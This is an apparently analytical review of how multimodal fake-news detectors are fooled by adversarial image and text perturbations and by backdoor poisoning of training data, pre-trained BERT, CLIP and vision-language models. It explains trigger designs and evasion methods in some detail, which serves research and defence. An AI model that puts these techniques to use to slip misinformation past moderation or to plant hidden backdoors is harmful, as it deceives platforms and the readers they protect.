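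Still, those classifiers had been trained to resist attacks, so larger budgets could have done much more damage. The five fake-news detectors had no such training, and a small ε may already have caused most of the damage the attack could do. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a similar plateau for FGSM on ImageNet, where error rates stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32 out of 255. All three settings of the 2022 evaluation fall within that range of ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that FGSM sometimes cannot fool a network on all pictures, however large ε becomes. FGSM takes a single step in a direction that was right only at the start, so a long step may overshoot.

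Saturation explains a flat curve for FGSM better than it does for PGD, which should keep lowering accuracy until it is close to zero. Athalye and colleagues say that any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0% once the attacker can change the input without limit. That rule assumes the attacker controls the whole input, but this attack changed only the images. For some posts, the text alone may have been enough to keep the label correct whatever the image showed. If that was true of 30% of the posts, no attack on images alone could have pushed accuracy below 30%. The researchers could have checked this by pairing each text with many different images and counting the posts whose label never changed.

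The other possibility is a fault in the test. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) identifies failures in many popular implementations of gradient attacks and in past evaluations, and proposes six automatic checks for them. Such failures make a model look more robust than it is, so correcting one would push accuracy below 30%. A mistake in the scale of ε would make the model look less robust than it is, because the pictures would have changed more than the paper reports.

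A few extra measurements would separate these explanations:

- accuracy at much smaller values of ε, to show where the fall begins;
- separate PGD results with a stated budget and a smaller step size;
- accuracy under random noise of the same strength.

A comparison with random noise matters because the detectors also failed on pictures that nobody had optimised to fool them. BDANN's accuracy was 36.30% when the researchers turned the people in the pictures into cartoons. If random noise had a similar effect, much of the damage at ε = 0.1 would come from the pictures looking unfamiliar, and less of it from the attack's use of gradients.

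### Did attention protect Att-RNN?

Att-RNN, the oldest of the five detectors, was slightly less accurate than the others on unaltered posts but held up best under attack. Chen and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, which they argue makes the detector's output depend on how well the picture and the words fit together.

It's a reasonable hypothesis that attention makes Att-RNN more resistant to image attacks, but the study didn't test this separately. Att-RNN also has a different text encoder from the other four detectors, and any of its design choices could have made the difference. The direct test would be to train Att-RNN with and without attention and attack both versions. It would also help to attack Att-RNN with images made for another detector. If those did more damage than images made with Att-RNN's own gradients, attention would probably be making the gradients less useful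 for the attack, and a better attack could get around it.

Accuracy under attack can also mislead by favouring a detector that was worse to begin with. As originally defined, DeepFool flips whatever label the detector first gave, even a wrong one. With only two labels, this makes a wrong answer right. If the attack flipped every label, a detector that started at 70% accuracy would fall to 30%, and one that started at 88% would fall to 12%. The weaker detector would seem more robust, although the attack had succeeded equally against both. This effect can't explain all the results, since it would have left BDANN nearer 12% than 30%, but it is a good reason to compare attack success rates as well.

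### Are newer image encoders any harder to fool?

Many recent detectors use CLIP or a large vision-language model (LVLM) instead of the older VGG19, but this hasn't removed the weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open LVLM that normally uses a CLIP image encoder, with full access to its gradients. The researchers ran 100 steps of APGD on 500 pictures from each of several datasets, then repeated the test with a stronger sequence of attacks. That sequence tries several correct answers as the target of the loss and retries the pictures that the first attempts failed to break.

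| Task | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for COCO photographs (CIDEr score) | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA, accuracy) | 42.86% | 6.20% | 6.52% | 0% |
| Average of four question-answering datasets (accuracy) | 54.55% | 14.04% | 12.48% | 0% |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions, and scores can exceed 100. Both budgets are within the common limit of 8/255, so these results don't depend on the heavy noise that ε = 0.1 allows.

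In the question-answering rows, doubling the budget barely changed the average accuracy, and accuracy on TextVQA rose slightly. The stronger attack then brought accuracy down to zero with the same ε, so the plateau was due to the weaker attack. The flat curve in the 2022 evaluation, where the five detectors plateaued at 30%, could have the same cause.

Attackers could also choose which wrong answer the model gave. In a smaller test with 25 photographs and three target captions for each, targeted attacks on the standard model succeeded almost every time, though each ran for 10,000 steps. Most of the damage seems to occur through the image encoder. The features that the language model received for an attacked picture had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 to those for the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.95 in a version whose encoder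 had been trained on altered pictures.

None of these tasks was fake-news detection, and LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small model by current standards. But a detector that uses CLIP to judge whether a caption fits its picture depends directly on CLIP's image vector, and CLIP is as easy to download as VGG19. The designers of such a system would need to run this kind of test on the whole detector before claiming that a newer encoder had made it more robust.

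## What happens when the text is attacked?

An attacker who has the gradient for an image can change every colour value slightly and still have a valid image. The same method doesn't work directly on text, because a text encoder such as EANN's turns each word into a fixed list of numbers. The gradient shows how to shift those numbers to raise the loss, but the shifted list almost never matches a real word, so the attacker usually can't write the altered input as text.

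In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues describe ways around this. Some attacks find a damaging point among the word vectors and then take the nearest real word, which may be too far away to have the same effect. Most attacks instead change the text directly, so every candidate is something a user could post. The attacker then has to search a huge number of options. If each of the 41 characters in the Mount Fuji caption could become any of 25 others, there would be 1,025 ways to change one character and about 40 billion ways to change four.

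The three text attacks of the 2022 evaluation choose among such options in different ways.

### HotFlip: ranking letters by their effect

HotFlip represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for that letter. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the 1 from column a to column b. One backward pass through the model gives the derivative of the loss J for every column at every position, and the attack uses these to estimate what each replacement would do:

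change in J ≈ ∂J/∂T_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂T_ij^(a)

Here T_ij is the j-th character of the i-th word. HotFlip chooses the replacement, or flip, with the largest estimated rise in loss.

Suppose a detector gives the Mount Fuji tweet a 70% probability of being fake, so its loss is 0.36. The table compares three possible flips, with invented numbers.

| Flip | Derivative for the new letter | Derivative for the old letter | Estimated change in loss |
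|---|---|---|---|
| clouds → clowds | 0.31 | −0.12 | +0.43 |
| Mount → Mounl | 0.09 | 0.02 | +0.07 |
| Japan → Jopan | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.18 |

HotFlip would choose "clowds". If the estimate were exact, the loss would rise to 0.79 and the probability of "fake" would fall to about 45%, so the detector would label the tweet real. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes at the same rate throughout the replacement. This is nearly true when an attacker changes a pixel very slightly, but a letter can only be replaced whole. If the loss rose by only 0.14, the detector would still give the tweet a 61% chance of being fake.

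Chen and colleagues combined HotFlip with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and tries further flips on each. This is safer than keeping only the best flip at each stage, because a flip that looks second best may work better in combination with others.

It's unclear how well HotFlip suits these detectors. The formula needs a model that reads individual characters, but EANN looks up whole words and BERT reads words or pieces of words. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can adapt HotFlip to word-level classifiers, but don't explain how they did so. They also mention training for up to 25 epochs, or passes through the data, although HotFlip's search requires no training. If they trained a separate character-level model and used its gradients, this was a transfer attack, which is weaker than the white-box attack they describe.

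### VIPER: random lookalikes

VIPER randomly swaps characters for lookalikes, with a probability p that Chen and colleagues set to 0.4. A five-letter word then has a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance of coming through unchanged, and "Lenticular" has a 0.6% chance. More often than not, all seven words in the Mount Fuji caption would contain at least one strange character. People can usually read such text, but if an encoder uses a fixed table of words, almost none of the altered text would match it. BERT can fall back on pieces of words, and some versions first strip accents from letters, which undoes some of the swaps. At p = 0.4, VIPER mostly removes information from the caption rather than adding evidence for the wrong label.

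### The search used for Weibo

Letter swaps don't work as well in Chinese, where a single character can be a whole word. For Weibo, Chen and colleagues used a method from the Security AI Challenger competition. It creates a set of candidates by replacing one or more randomly chosen tokens (the units into which a model divides text) in the original post. A local model then scores the candidates, and the ten best become the starting texts for the next round. The process runs for 30 rounds.

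The scores come from the local model, so a text that fools it may not fool the detectors. Chen and colleagues don't describe the local model in detail or give a limit on how many tokens the search may change in total, so it's hard to say how strong the attack was.

### A loss of no more than ten points

On the 1,000 posts with altered texts and original images, no detector lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, whereas the image attacks had reduced the accuracy of all five to about 30%. The altered texts remained fairly readable, but Chen and colleagues say people could easily spot the changes.

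A small loss of accuracy could mean that the text encoders are robust, that the attacks were weak, or that the detectors made little use of the text. In the original tests of EANN on Twitter, it was about 12 points more accurate than an image-only model, so a detector that had only the picture to rely on might lose roughly that much. VIPER makes so many words unrecognisable that a text encoder could fail almost completely, and the detector would still lose only about as much accuracy as Chen and colleagues observed.

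The Weibo result is slightly better evidence of robustness. EANN beat the image-only model by about 21 points there, so a loss of ten points would suggest that some useful information in the text survived. These comparisons are approximate, because the image-only model was trained separately and a detector trained on both inputs may perform badly when its text turns to gibberish. An attack that pushes the text towards the wrong label can also do more damage than one that just removes information. HotFlip is supposed to do this, so its failure to do more damage would be informative if we knew that it had worked as intended. Giving the same detectors blank captions and measuring the loss would have been a simple and helpful control.

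Of the five detectors, Chen and colleagues describe EANN and MVAE as sensitive to attacks on text, and Att-RNN, BDANN and SpotFake as insensitive. BDANN and SpotFake both use BERT, which might explain their resistance. But the text encoder can't be the whole explanation, because Att-RNN uses an LSTM, a close relative of the BiLSTM in MVAE.

### Text-only detectors under stronger attacks

Tests on text-only detectors rule out one of these explanations, because these detectors have no image to rely on. *All Your Fake Detector are Belong to Us* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2021) tested four black-box attacks on fake-news detectors of four designs, trained on three datasets. Recurrent networks were more robust than the other designs, which included a convolutional network and a simple multilayer network. None of the four was a pre-trained language model like BERT.

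The BODEGA benchmark includes such models. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers: a BiLSTM, BERT, and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma. The attacks could query a classifier an unlimited number of times. The researchers tested about 400 texts for each task.

Comparing two of the eight attacks shows how much the result depends on the method. DeepWordBug and BERT-ATTACK both look for important words, but DeepWordBug misspells them so that the classifier no longer recognises them, while BERT-ATTACK replaces them with words that BERT predicts are likely in the context. The table gives the share of decisions that each attack changed, averaged over the four classifiers.

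| Task | DeepWordBug | BERT-ATTACK | Queries per text, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news | 33% | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda | 26% | 72% | 76 |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours | 19% | 62% | 860 |

Replacing words changed two to four times as many decisions as misspelling them. Both Twitter attacks in the 2022 evaluation changed characters, so their results probably understate what an attacker could do by altering the text. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, did keep the meaning closer to the original, with average scores of 0.70 to 0.83 on BODEGA's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 to 0.72 for BERT-ATTACK, which replaces them.

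The choice of encoder affects robustness to misspellings much more than robustness to replaced words. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a paper from a competition on attacking such classifiers, reports results for both BERT and the BiLSTM. On what appears to be the partisan-news task, misspelling words with DeepWordBug changed 29% of BERT's decisions and 53% of the BiLSTM's, while replacing words with BERT-ATTACK changed 96% and 98%. If Chen and colleagues had used only character attacks and found BERT-based detectors robust, replacing words could have reversed that conclusion.

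Bigger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. The BiLSTM was the most vulnerable, but BERT was generally more robust than the much larger Gemma models, except on partisan news. In fact-checking, the best targeted attack on the larger Gemma model scored 27% higher than the best one on BERT, even though Gemma was more accurate on unaltered texts. Przybyła and colleagues couldn't explain this.

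### How many of these successes are real?

An attack on a text-only classifier can also count as successful because it changed what the text says. Przybyła and colleagues examined 80 successful examples by hand, taking the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores in each task from BERT-ATTACK's attacks on the BiLSTM. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours and five were fact-checking claims.

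One claim correctly gave 1986 as the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*, and the attack changed it to 1987. The classifier changed its verdict, which BODEGA counts as a successful attack, but the altered claim was false and the new verdict was right. Since these 80 examples had the best scores, the problem is probably more common among the rest. The success rates in the table therefore overstate how often an attacker fools the classifier, though the difference between the two attacks is large enough to take seriously.

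Partisan news had only one such case in 20. A news article repeats its message many times, so changing a few words in one sentence rarely changes that message. A post with one short caption repeats less, so changing a name or number matters more.

### What can an attacker do with 50 tries?

BERT-ATTACK used hundreds of queries on long texts. A 2024 study by Przybyła and colleagues generally allowed only 50 queries per text and introduced TREPAT, an attack using language models to rephrase passages. One version, TREPAT-simple, submits the rephrased text directly. The other, TREPAT-full, breaks each rephrasing into small changes and adds them gradually, keeping the five best versions as it goes. The table shows the share of the BERT classifier's decisions that the attacks changed.

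| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT-full | TREPAT-simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Strongly partisan news | 709 | 0% | 19% | 30% |

BERT-ATTACK changed almost all of BERT's decisions on partisan news when it had unlimited queries, but none when it was limited to 50. The attack first tests how much each word matters, and a 700-word article has too many words to test within that limit. Because the classifier itself was no more robust in the second case, a robustness figure for text means very little unless it is reported with how many queries the attack was allowed.

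The limit also helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Ali and colleagues found that detectors generally became more robust when they took in longer texts, while Przybyła and colleagues list long inputs as a risk factor in the BODEGA paper. The studies measured length differently, since Ali and colleagues varied their detectors' input length, whereas BODEGA compares tasks. But long texts do give an attacker more places to make changes, and finding the right places takes more queries. Length can therefore help an attacker who can make many queries, while giving some protection against one who can make only a few. Most tweets are too short to get much of that protection.

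TREPAT-simple changed more decisions partly because it changed more of the text. In propaganda detection, its average meaning score was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT-full. The two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those from the best competing attack. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT as better at keeping the meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They were less convinced that its texts sounded natural, and for fact-checking they preferred the competing attack. This comparison doesn't show how often TREPAT's texts kept their original label.

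TREPAT still has more information than most real users would, because it receives the classifier's score after every attempt, whereas a platform would normally reveal only whether it had accepted the post. However, the researchers note that someone who attacks the same classifier repeatedly could learn which changes tend to work and need fewer queries for each new post. That advantage might disappear if the platform updated its classifier often.

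### Rewriting the style

Some attackers may not need to query the detector. Many text-only detectors learn to associate a sensational tone with fake news and a measured tone with real news, so changing the tone can be enough to fool them. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used a language model to rewrite fake articles in the style of a mainstream news outlet and real ones in the style of a tabloid, then tested 13 text-only detectors on the rewritten articles.

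Wu and colleagues measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the detector flags. BERT's score dropped by 12.7 points on articles from PolitiFact, 5.5 on celebrity news from GossipCop and 24.6 on the Labeled Unreliable News (LUN) dataset. Across the ten detectors trained for the task, losses ranged from 2.6 to 31.8 points. The largest loss, 38.3 points, was for LLaMA2-13B, a general language model that they prompted to judge articles without training it to do so.

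The attack used no gradients or scores and did not try to find out which words mattered to a particular detector. It required about as much knowledge of the detector as VIPER, yet it lowered BERT's performance on LUN by more than twice as much as any text attack lowered the detectors' performance in the 2022 evaluation. The comparison is loose because the measures and datasets differ. Still, it suggests that an attacker who understands what detectors generally look for can do more with fluent text than with strange characters, and readers would have much less reason to be suspicious.

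However, these losses come from rewriting both real and fake articles, and someone spreading fake news can't restyle a newspaper's reports. The combined F1 score doesn't show how much of the loss came from fake articles passing as real. The small losses on GossipCop show that style matters much more on some datasets than on others. A detector can look robust to a change of style only because style was never a useful clue in its training data.

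More recent work has found similar weaknesses. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) found that using language models to change the emotional tone of articles substantially reduced the performance of even the strongest text-based detectors. In particular, the detectors tended to label neutral articles as real. *A Comprehensive Approach to Fake News Detection with Adversarial Training* (Cristescu and Spînu, 2026) found that subtle changes to words could still cause RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to misclassify articles.

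Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, instead changed the format of false headlines, turning them into multiple-choice questions, translation requests and long passages to summarise. They found that Llama 3.1-8B, working from its own knowledge, was poor at recognising the false claims inside them. But they tested a language model's responses to requests, so we can't tell from their results how a trained classifier would label the same headlines in a post.

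A detector that ignored the text completely would pass every test of resistance to rewording, so a good detector must also respond to meaning. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) tests for this, including whether a detector can interpret how words combine and use basic facts about political parties. A detector should keep its verdict when only the wording changes, but reassess it if the claim changes. The 2022 evaluation of text-and-image detectors tested only whether they kept their verdicts, so its results can't distinguish a detector that responded to the meaning of the altered captions from one that ignored them.

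### When the picture stays the same

These text-only results don't measure how often the same attack would fool a detector that also uses the image. Suppose a detector adds a text score to an image score and labels a post fake when the total is above zero. A fake post starts with 1.5 from the text and 2 from the image. An attack lowers the text score to −1, which would make a text-only detector label the post real. The combined score is still 1, so the detector that uses both labels the post fake, with a probability of 73%. If the image score had been 0.5, the total after the attack would have been −0.5, and the detector would have labeled the post real.

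The Mount Fuji tweet is an extreme case, since a text-only model labelled it real even unaltered. An attacker would gain very little by rewording such a caption. An attacker could gain much more by rewording a wildly sensational claim attached to an ordinary photograph, because the wording may be the only sign that the post is fake. The damage a text attack does to a detector that uses both inputs therefore depends on how many posts of each kind are in the data, so a 90% success rate on text alone isn't enough to predict it.

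The effect is harder to predict in newer detectors. If a detector weights its features by how well CLIP matches the caption to the picture, rewriting the caption can also change the influence of the unaltered picture. To measure this, researchers would need to run word-replacement and style attacks on the captions of real text-and-image posts, leave the pictures unchanged, and compare the results with those for a text-only version of the same detector. The 2026 study of emotional tone lists text-and-image detection as future work.

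## What can someone who tampers with training do?

To plant a backdoor, a malicious developer might take some of the fake posts in the training data, set a few pixels in each picture to full brightness as the trigger, and change the label from "fake" to "real". The remaining fake posts keep the label "fake" and look the same except for the bright pixels. The detector can get a low penalty on both groups only by using those pixels to tell them apart.

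In the simplest detector, whose score is a weighted sum, the mark would end up with a large negative weight:

s = (score from the rest of the post) − 5 · (1 if the mark is present, 0 if not)

Without the mark, the Mount Fuji tweet might score 2, an 88% probability of being fake. If the person posting it adds the bright pixels, the score falls to −3 and the probability to 5%. This attack uses one large weight that the developer created on purpose, whereas FGSM exploits many small weights at once. The person posting only needs to know what the mark looks like.

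Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described this risk for anyone who outsources training, which can take weeks on many processors. Their backdoored networks performed at a state-of-the-art level on the customer's training and validation samples and misbehaved only on inputs that the attacker had chosen. Chen and colleagues accordingly give the attacker two aims:

- on unaltered posts, the backdoored detector should be no less accurate than an honestly trained one;
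- on posts with the trigger, it should return the attacker's chosen label where an honest detector wouldn't.

The second aim is worthless without the first, because a customer who finds that the detector does badly on ordinary posts won't use it.

### Bright pixels in the pictures

Chen and colleagues added triggers of 4, 7 or 13 bright pixels to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of BDANN's Twitter training examples. Accuracy generally fell further with bigger triggers and with a larger share of examples containing them. The exception was the 13-pixel trigger in 10% of examples, which lowered accuracy more than this pattern would predict.

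These triggers are tiny. Thirteen pixels make up 0.026% of a 224 by 224 picture. The original images were about 400 by 600 pixels, so if the researchers added the marks before resizing, each bright pixel would have partly blended into its neighbours. If the detector couldn't pick up the mark, the altered posts would have served only as mislabelled examples, which lower accuracy without any backdoor. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) tested a fake-face detector against one attack that only swapped training labels and another that also used a trigger. The same comparison for BDANN would show how much of the damage the bright pixels caused.

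### A meaningless word at the end of the text

For the text experiment, Chen and colleagues added a trigger word ("lol", "cf", "bb" or "well") to the end of randomly chosen training texts and labelled those posts "real". The choice of word made very little difference. Accuracy again fell as the share of examples with a trigger rose, from close to 88% without tampering to 63.70% when half had one.

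Chen and colleagues took their text triggers from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), which is about a different attack. In that attack, someone plants a backdoor in a pre-trained language model by tampering with its weights, then offers the model for download, for example as a copy of a standard one. The backdoor can survive after a user trains the model further for their own task. This would be a realistic threat to BDANN and SpotFake, which both start from a pre-trained BERT. But Chen and colleagues describe adding triggers to the detector's own training texts, so their result doesn't measure this threat.

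"Well" also differs from the other triggers because people often use it in ordinary posts, where it could set off the backdoor by accident. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) deliberately uses ordinary words so that the backdoor works without anyone inserting a trigger. But frequent misfires make a backdoor easier to notice. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often "well" misfired.

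### Did the backdoors work?

The experiments don't answer this, because Chen and colleagues report one overall accuracy for each setting and don't state whether the test posts carried the trigger. Two very different detectors can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 posts and that 300 of them are fakes with the trigger:

| | Right on 700 unmarked posts | Right on 300 marked fakes | Overall accuracy | Marked fakes labelled real |
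|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working backdoor | 616 (88%) | 21 (7%) | 63.7% | 93% |
| Damaged detector | 446 (64%) | 191 (64%) | 63.7% | 36% |

The first detector meets both aims and would pass the customer's checks. The second does badly on ordinary posts and the trigger has no effect on it, so it meets neither aim.

The published results give some conflicting clues about which case is closer to the truth. If every test post had carried the trigger word and the backdoor had worked perfectly, BDANN would have labelled everything real. Its accuracy would then have equalled the share of real posts, which *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2015* (Boididou, Andreadou and colleagues, 2015) gives as 32% for its test set. The reported accuracy was 63.70%, so the backdoor probably failed on some posts, or some posts lacked the trigger word, or both.

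In the image experiment, bigger triggers did more damage. This suggests that at least some test posts were marked, because a more visible trigger should help the detector treat unmarked posts normally. But when Chen and colleagues plotted the text features of Weibo test posts, real and fake posts were more mixed up in two backdoored versions of BDANN than in a clean one. They conclude that the backdoor made the detector worse at extracting features from text. If that is also true for unmarked posts, the attack failed in its first aim.

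A better protocol uses two test sets. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained each image classifier first on clean data and then again on poisoned data, with a 3-by-3-pixel white square as the trigger. One test set had no changes, and the other had the square on every picture that didn't already belong to the attacker's chosen class. For backdoors, the attack success rate is usually the share of this second set that gets the chosen label. An untampered detector would also let some of the marked fakes through, so it's worth running one on the second set for comparison.

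### Is it realistic to poison half the training data?

A malicious developer can mark as many training posts as they like, so marking 50% of them is possible. But it's a very strong assumption, since a customer who opened the training file would see that half the texts ended in "cf". Ordinary users who could only add their own posts would be even less likely to reach that share.

Marking so many posts also works against the first aim. According to Boididou and colleagues, 7,032 (58%) of the 12,040 training tweets are fake. If someone marks a random half of the tweets and labels that half real, about 29% of the training set is mislabeled, and only the other half is left to train the detector on ordinary posts.

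Later attacks on related detectors needed much less poisoned data. In *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) normally poisoned 5% of the training examples outside the chosen class. As they raised the share from 1% to 7%, the success rate rose by smaller and smaller amounts. Chen and colleagues tried no share below 10%, so their experiment doesn't show how little poisoning is enough to compromise BDANN.

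### Do pictures of trending events matter more?

Chen and colleagues attribute the exception at 13 pixels and 10% to where the triggers landed. They randomly chose which training examples to mark, and here almost all the triggers happened to fall on pictures of two heavily shared events, "sandy" (Hurricane Sandy) and "sochi" (the Sochi Olympics). They argue that the marked examples had more influence because they covered more tweets, and conclude that marking pictures of trending events does more damage than using a bigger trigger or marking more posts.

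The make-up of the dataset casts doubt on this explanation. Of the 12,040 training tweets that Boididou and colleagues list, 10,223 are about Hurricane Sandy and 274 are about Sochi, which together make up 87%. With triggers placed at random on about 1,200 tweets, the share landing on these two events would rarely differ from 87% by more than two percentage points in any setting. If "almost all" means something like 87%, it applies to every setting and can't explain why one of them was different.

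The explanation makes more sense if the researchers randomly selected pictures rather than tweets. The two events account for 236 of the 361 training pictures, and some pictures appear in far more tweets than others. A fake picture of Hurricane Sandy appears in about 90 tweets on average, compared with 32 for a real one. Selecting 10% of the pictures would give only 36, so the number of marked tweets could vary a lot from one selection to the next. The exceptional setting may have had far more than 10% of its tweets marked.

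Chen and colleagues answer their second research question by saying that the backdoor reduces accuracy on trending events, but the standard test set has no posts about either event. *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2016) lists the six events in the test set, which include an earthquake in Nepal and a solar eclipse. Another, "Syrian Boy", consists of a single picture in 1,786 fake tweets, nearly half of the 3,781 tweets in the 2015 test set. The 2022 evaluation used a smaller test set, so the share may differ there, but Chen and colleagues mention "syrian" as one of the fake-news keywords. If a retrained detector classified that one picture differently, its accuracy could shift by tens of percentage points regardless of the trigger's effect.

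The trending-event finding is still a hypothesis based on one setting, but repeated runs could settle it. Researchers could keep the trigger at 13 pixels, mark the same number of tweets each time, and train perhaps 20 detectors for each of three placements: only on Sandy and Sochi tweets, only on tweets from the other nine events, and at random. The other events have 1,543 tweets, just enough to mark 10% of the training set. If the Sandy and Sochi group did consistently worse, the choice of event would matter. If the groups did equally well, the original effect probably came from the number of marked tweets. If detectors within one group varied as much as the exceptional setting differed from neighbouring settings, chance could explain the result.

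### Backdoors in related detectors

No one appears to have published a backdoor test of a text-and-image fake-news detector since the 2022 evaluation. The closest test is on hateful memes, which are pictures with text in them. *Meme Trojan* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) poisoned only 1% of the training data, ran each experiment three times and reported clean accuracy and attack success separately. The trigger is a pair of dots at the end of the text in the picture. The image encoder can detect the dots directly, and the software that reads the text can pass them to the text encoder. The table shows the results for VisualBERT, one of six detectors.

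| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success, text typed in by hand | Attack success, text read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (FBHM) | 65.6% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Reddit (MAMI) | 72.3% | 94.1% | 53.5% |
| Twitter (HarMeme) | 78.8% | 98.9% | 66.1% |

Attack success was lower with the software because it often failed to recognise the dots. These figures are much clearer evidence that the trigger worked than overall accuracy is. They are less conclusive about the first aim, because the main comparison doesn't include the accuracy of untampered detectors.

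Jin and colleagues did measure that difference, on rumour detectors that use the replies to a post but not images. Their trigger is a set of extra replies, so the attacker doesn't change the original post. Against a standard network, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on all three datasets, while clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points. However, the added replies were lists of numbers fed to the detector, and the researchers leave it to future work to turn them into sensible text that someone could post.

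An attacker may not need a trigger if the detector keeps learning from new posts. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (2023) examines how someone could add misleading training data to make such a detector misjudge one news item without altering the item. Its initial tests used logistic regression, a much simpler model than BDANN.

### When the trigger has two parts

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a text-and-image detector that activates only when both the text and the image contain a trigger. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) introduced this design for models that answer questions about pictures. Its main advantage for the attacker is that it is hard to discover, because someone who stumbles on one trigger won't see anything unusual. But the model learned the text trigger far more easily than the visual one, and without precautions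 it relied on the text trigger alone.

Later studies found the same imbalance. In the *Meme Trojan* tests on the Facebook data, text triggers alone succeeded 96% to 100% of the time across the six detectors, and image triggers alone 66% to 82%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tried to correct the imbalance in large vision-language models by adding training examples that had only one of the two triggers and no backdoor response. Text triggers alone still succeeded much more often than image triggers alone, and the two together generally became less effective. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) tested models that generate images. In one setting, the text trigger accounted for 0.974 of the backdoor's success and the image trigger for 0.006.

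These results are the opposite of those from the 2022 evaluation's test-time attacks, where altering images did far more damage than altering text. Both can be true because a fixed word is an easy pattern for a detector to learn during training, even if changing a few letters at test time does little harm.

A backdoor planted through one type of input, text or images, may also be triggered through the other. *Under the Skin* (2026) planted text-only backdoors in 13 public vision-language models, then gave the models ordinary text with specially altered images. In some cases, the images triggered the backdoor more effectively than the original trigger word did. Removing suspicious words from posts would therefore not fully protect a detector.

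### Poisoned image-text encoders

An attacker can also undermine detectors that use CLIP by tampering with CLIP's training instead of the detector's. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes an attack that adds a 16-by-16-pixel patch to a small subset of training images and replaces their captions with ones such as "a photo of a banana". CLIP then learns to place any picture with the patch close to captions about bananas. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that poisoning even an extremely small share of the data can be enough for an attack to work.

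The attacker may not have to change the captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) explains that an attacker can add the patch to pictures whose captions already mention the chosen subject. An inspector who compared those pictures with their captions would find no mismatch.

A fake-news detector that uses CLIP to judge whether a caption fits its picture could then accept a marked picture as a good match for a false caption on the chosen subject. Whether that would change the verdict depends on the classifier that the designers train on top of CLIP, which this attacker doesn't control. But designers often leave CLIP's weights frozen, in which case training the detector wouldn't remove the backdoor. Checking the detector's training posts wouldn't reveal it either, because the backdoor is in CLIP.

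## Do attacks on text and image together do more damage?

The detector from the earlier example adds a text score to an image score and labels a post "fake" if the total is above 0. This time, a fake post scores 1.0 for its text and 1.5 for its image. An attack on the text can lower the total by 1.0, and an attack on the image can lower it by 2.0.

| Attack | Text score | Image score | Total | Probability of "fake" | Label |
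|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 92% | Fake |
| Text only | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% | Fake |
| Image only | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | Fake |
| Both | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 38% | Real |

Chen and colleagues give an example in which MVAE still caught a fake post when they only added a patch to its picture or only replaced one word of its text, but missed it when they did both. They don't report the scores, so it's unclear whether the two effects added up or the new word changed how MVAE used the picture.

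How often this happens in the additive detector depends on how far above 0 the posts start. If the attacks remove the same amounts from every post, the text attack flips fakes with totals below 1, the image attack those below 2, and the joint attack those below 3. With 100 fakes spread evenly between 0 and 4, the attacks flip 25, 50 and 75 posts, so the joint damage equals the sum of the other two. If all 100 start between 2 and 3, the separate attacks flip none and the joint attack flips all of them. If they all start below 1, any of the three attacks flips every post. A joint attack can therefore flip far more posts than the two separate attacks combined, even when neither attack makes the other more effective.

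### Three joint scenarios, one set of numbers

Chen and colleagues describe three ways of attacking both the text and the image in a post. In the simplest, a malicious user works alone, adding FGSM noise to the image and swapping characters in the text with VIPER.

In another scenario, a developer and a user work together to protect a set of popular fake stories. The developer plants a backdoor in the image encoder, marking only 10% of the training images so that the backdoor is hard to notice. The user adds the trigger to each picture and alters the text with VIPER. A reliable backdoor would force the label on its own, so altering the text helps only if the trigger sometimes fails.

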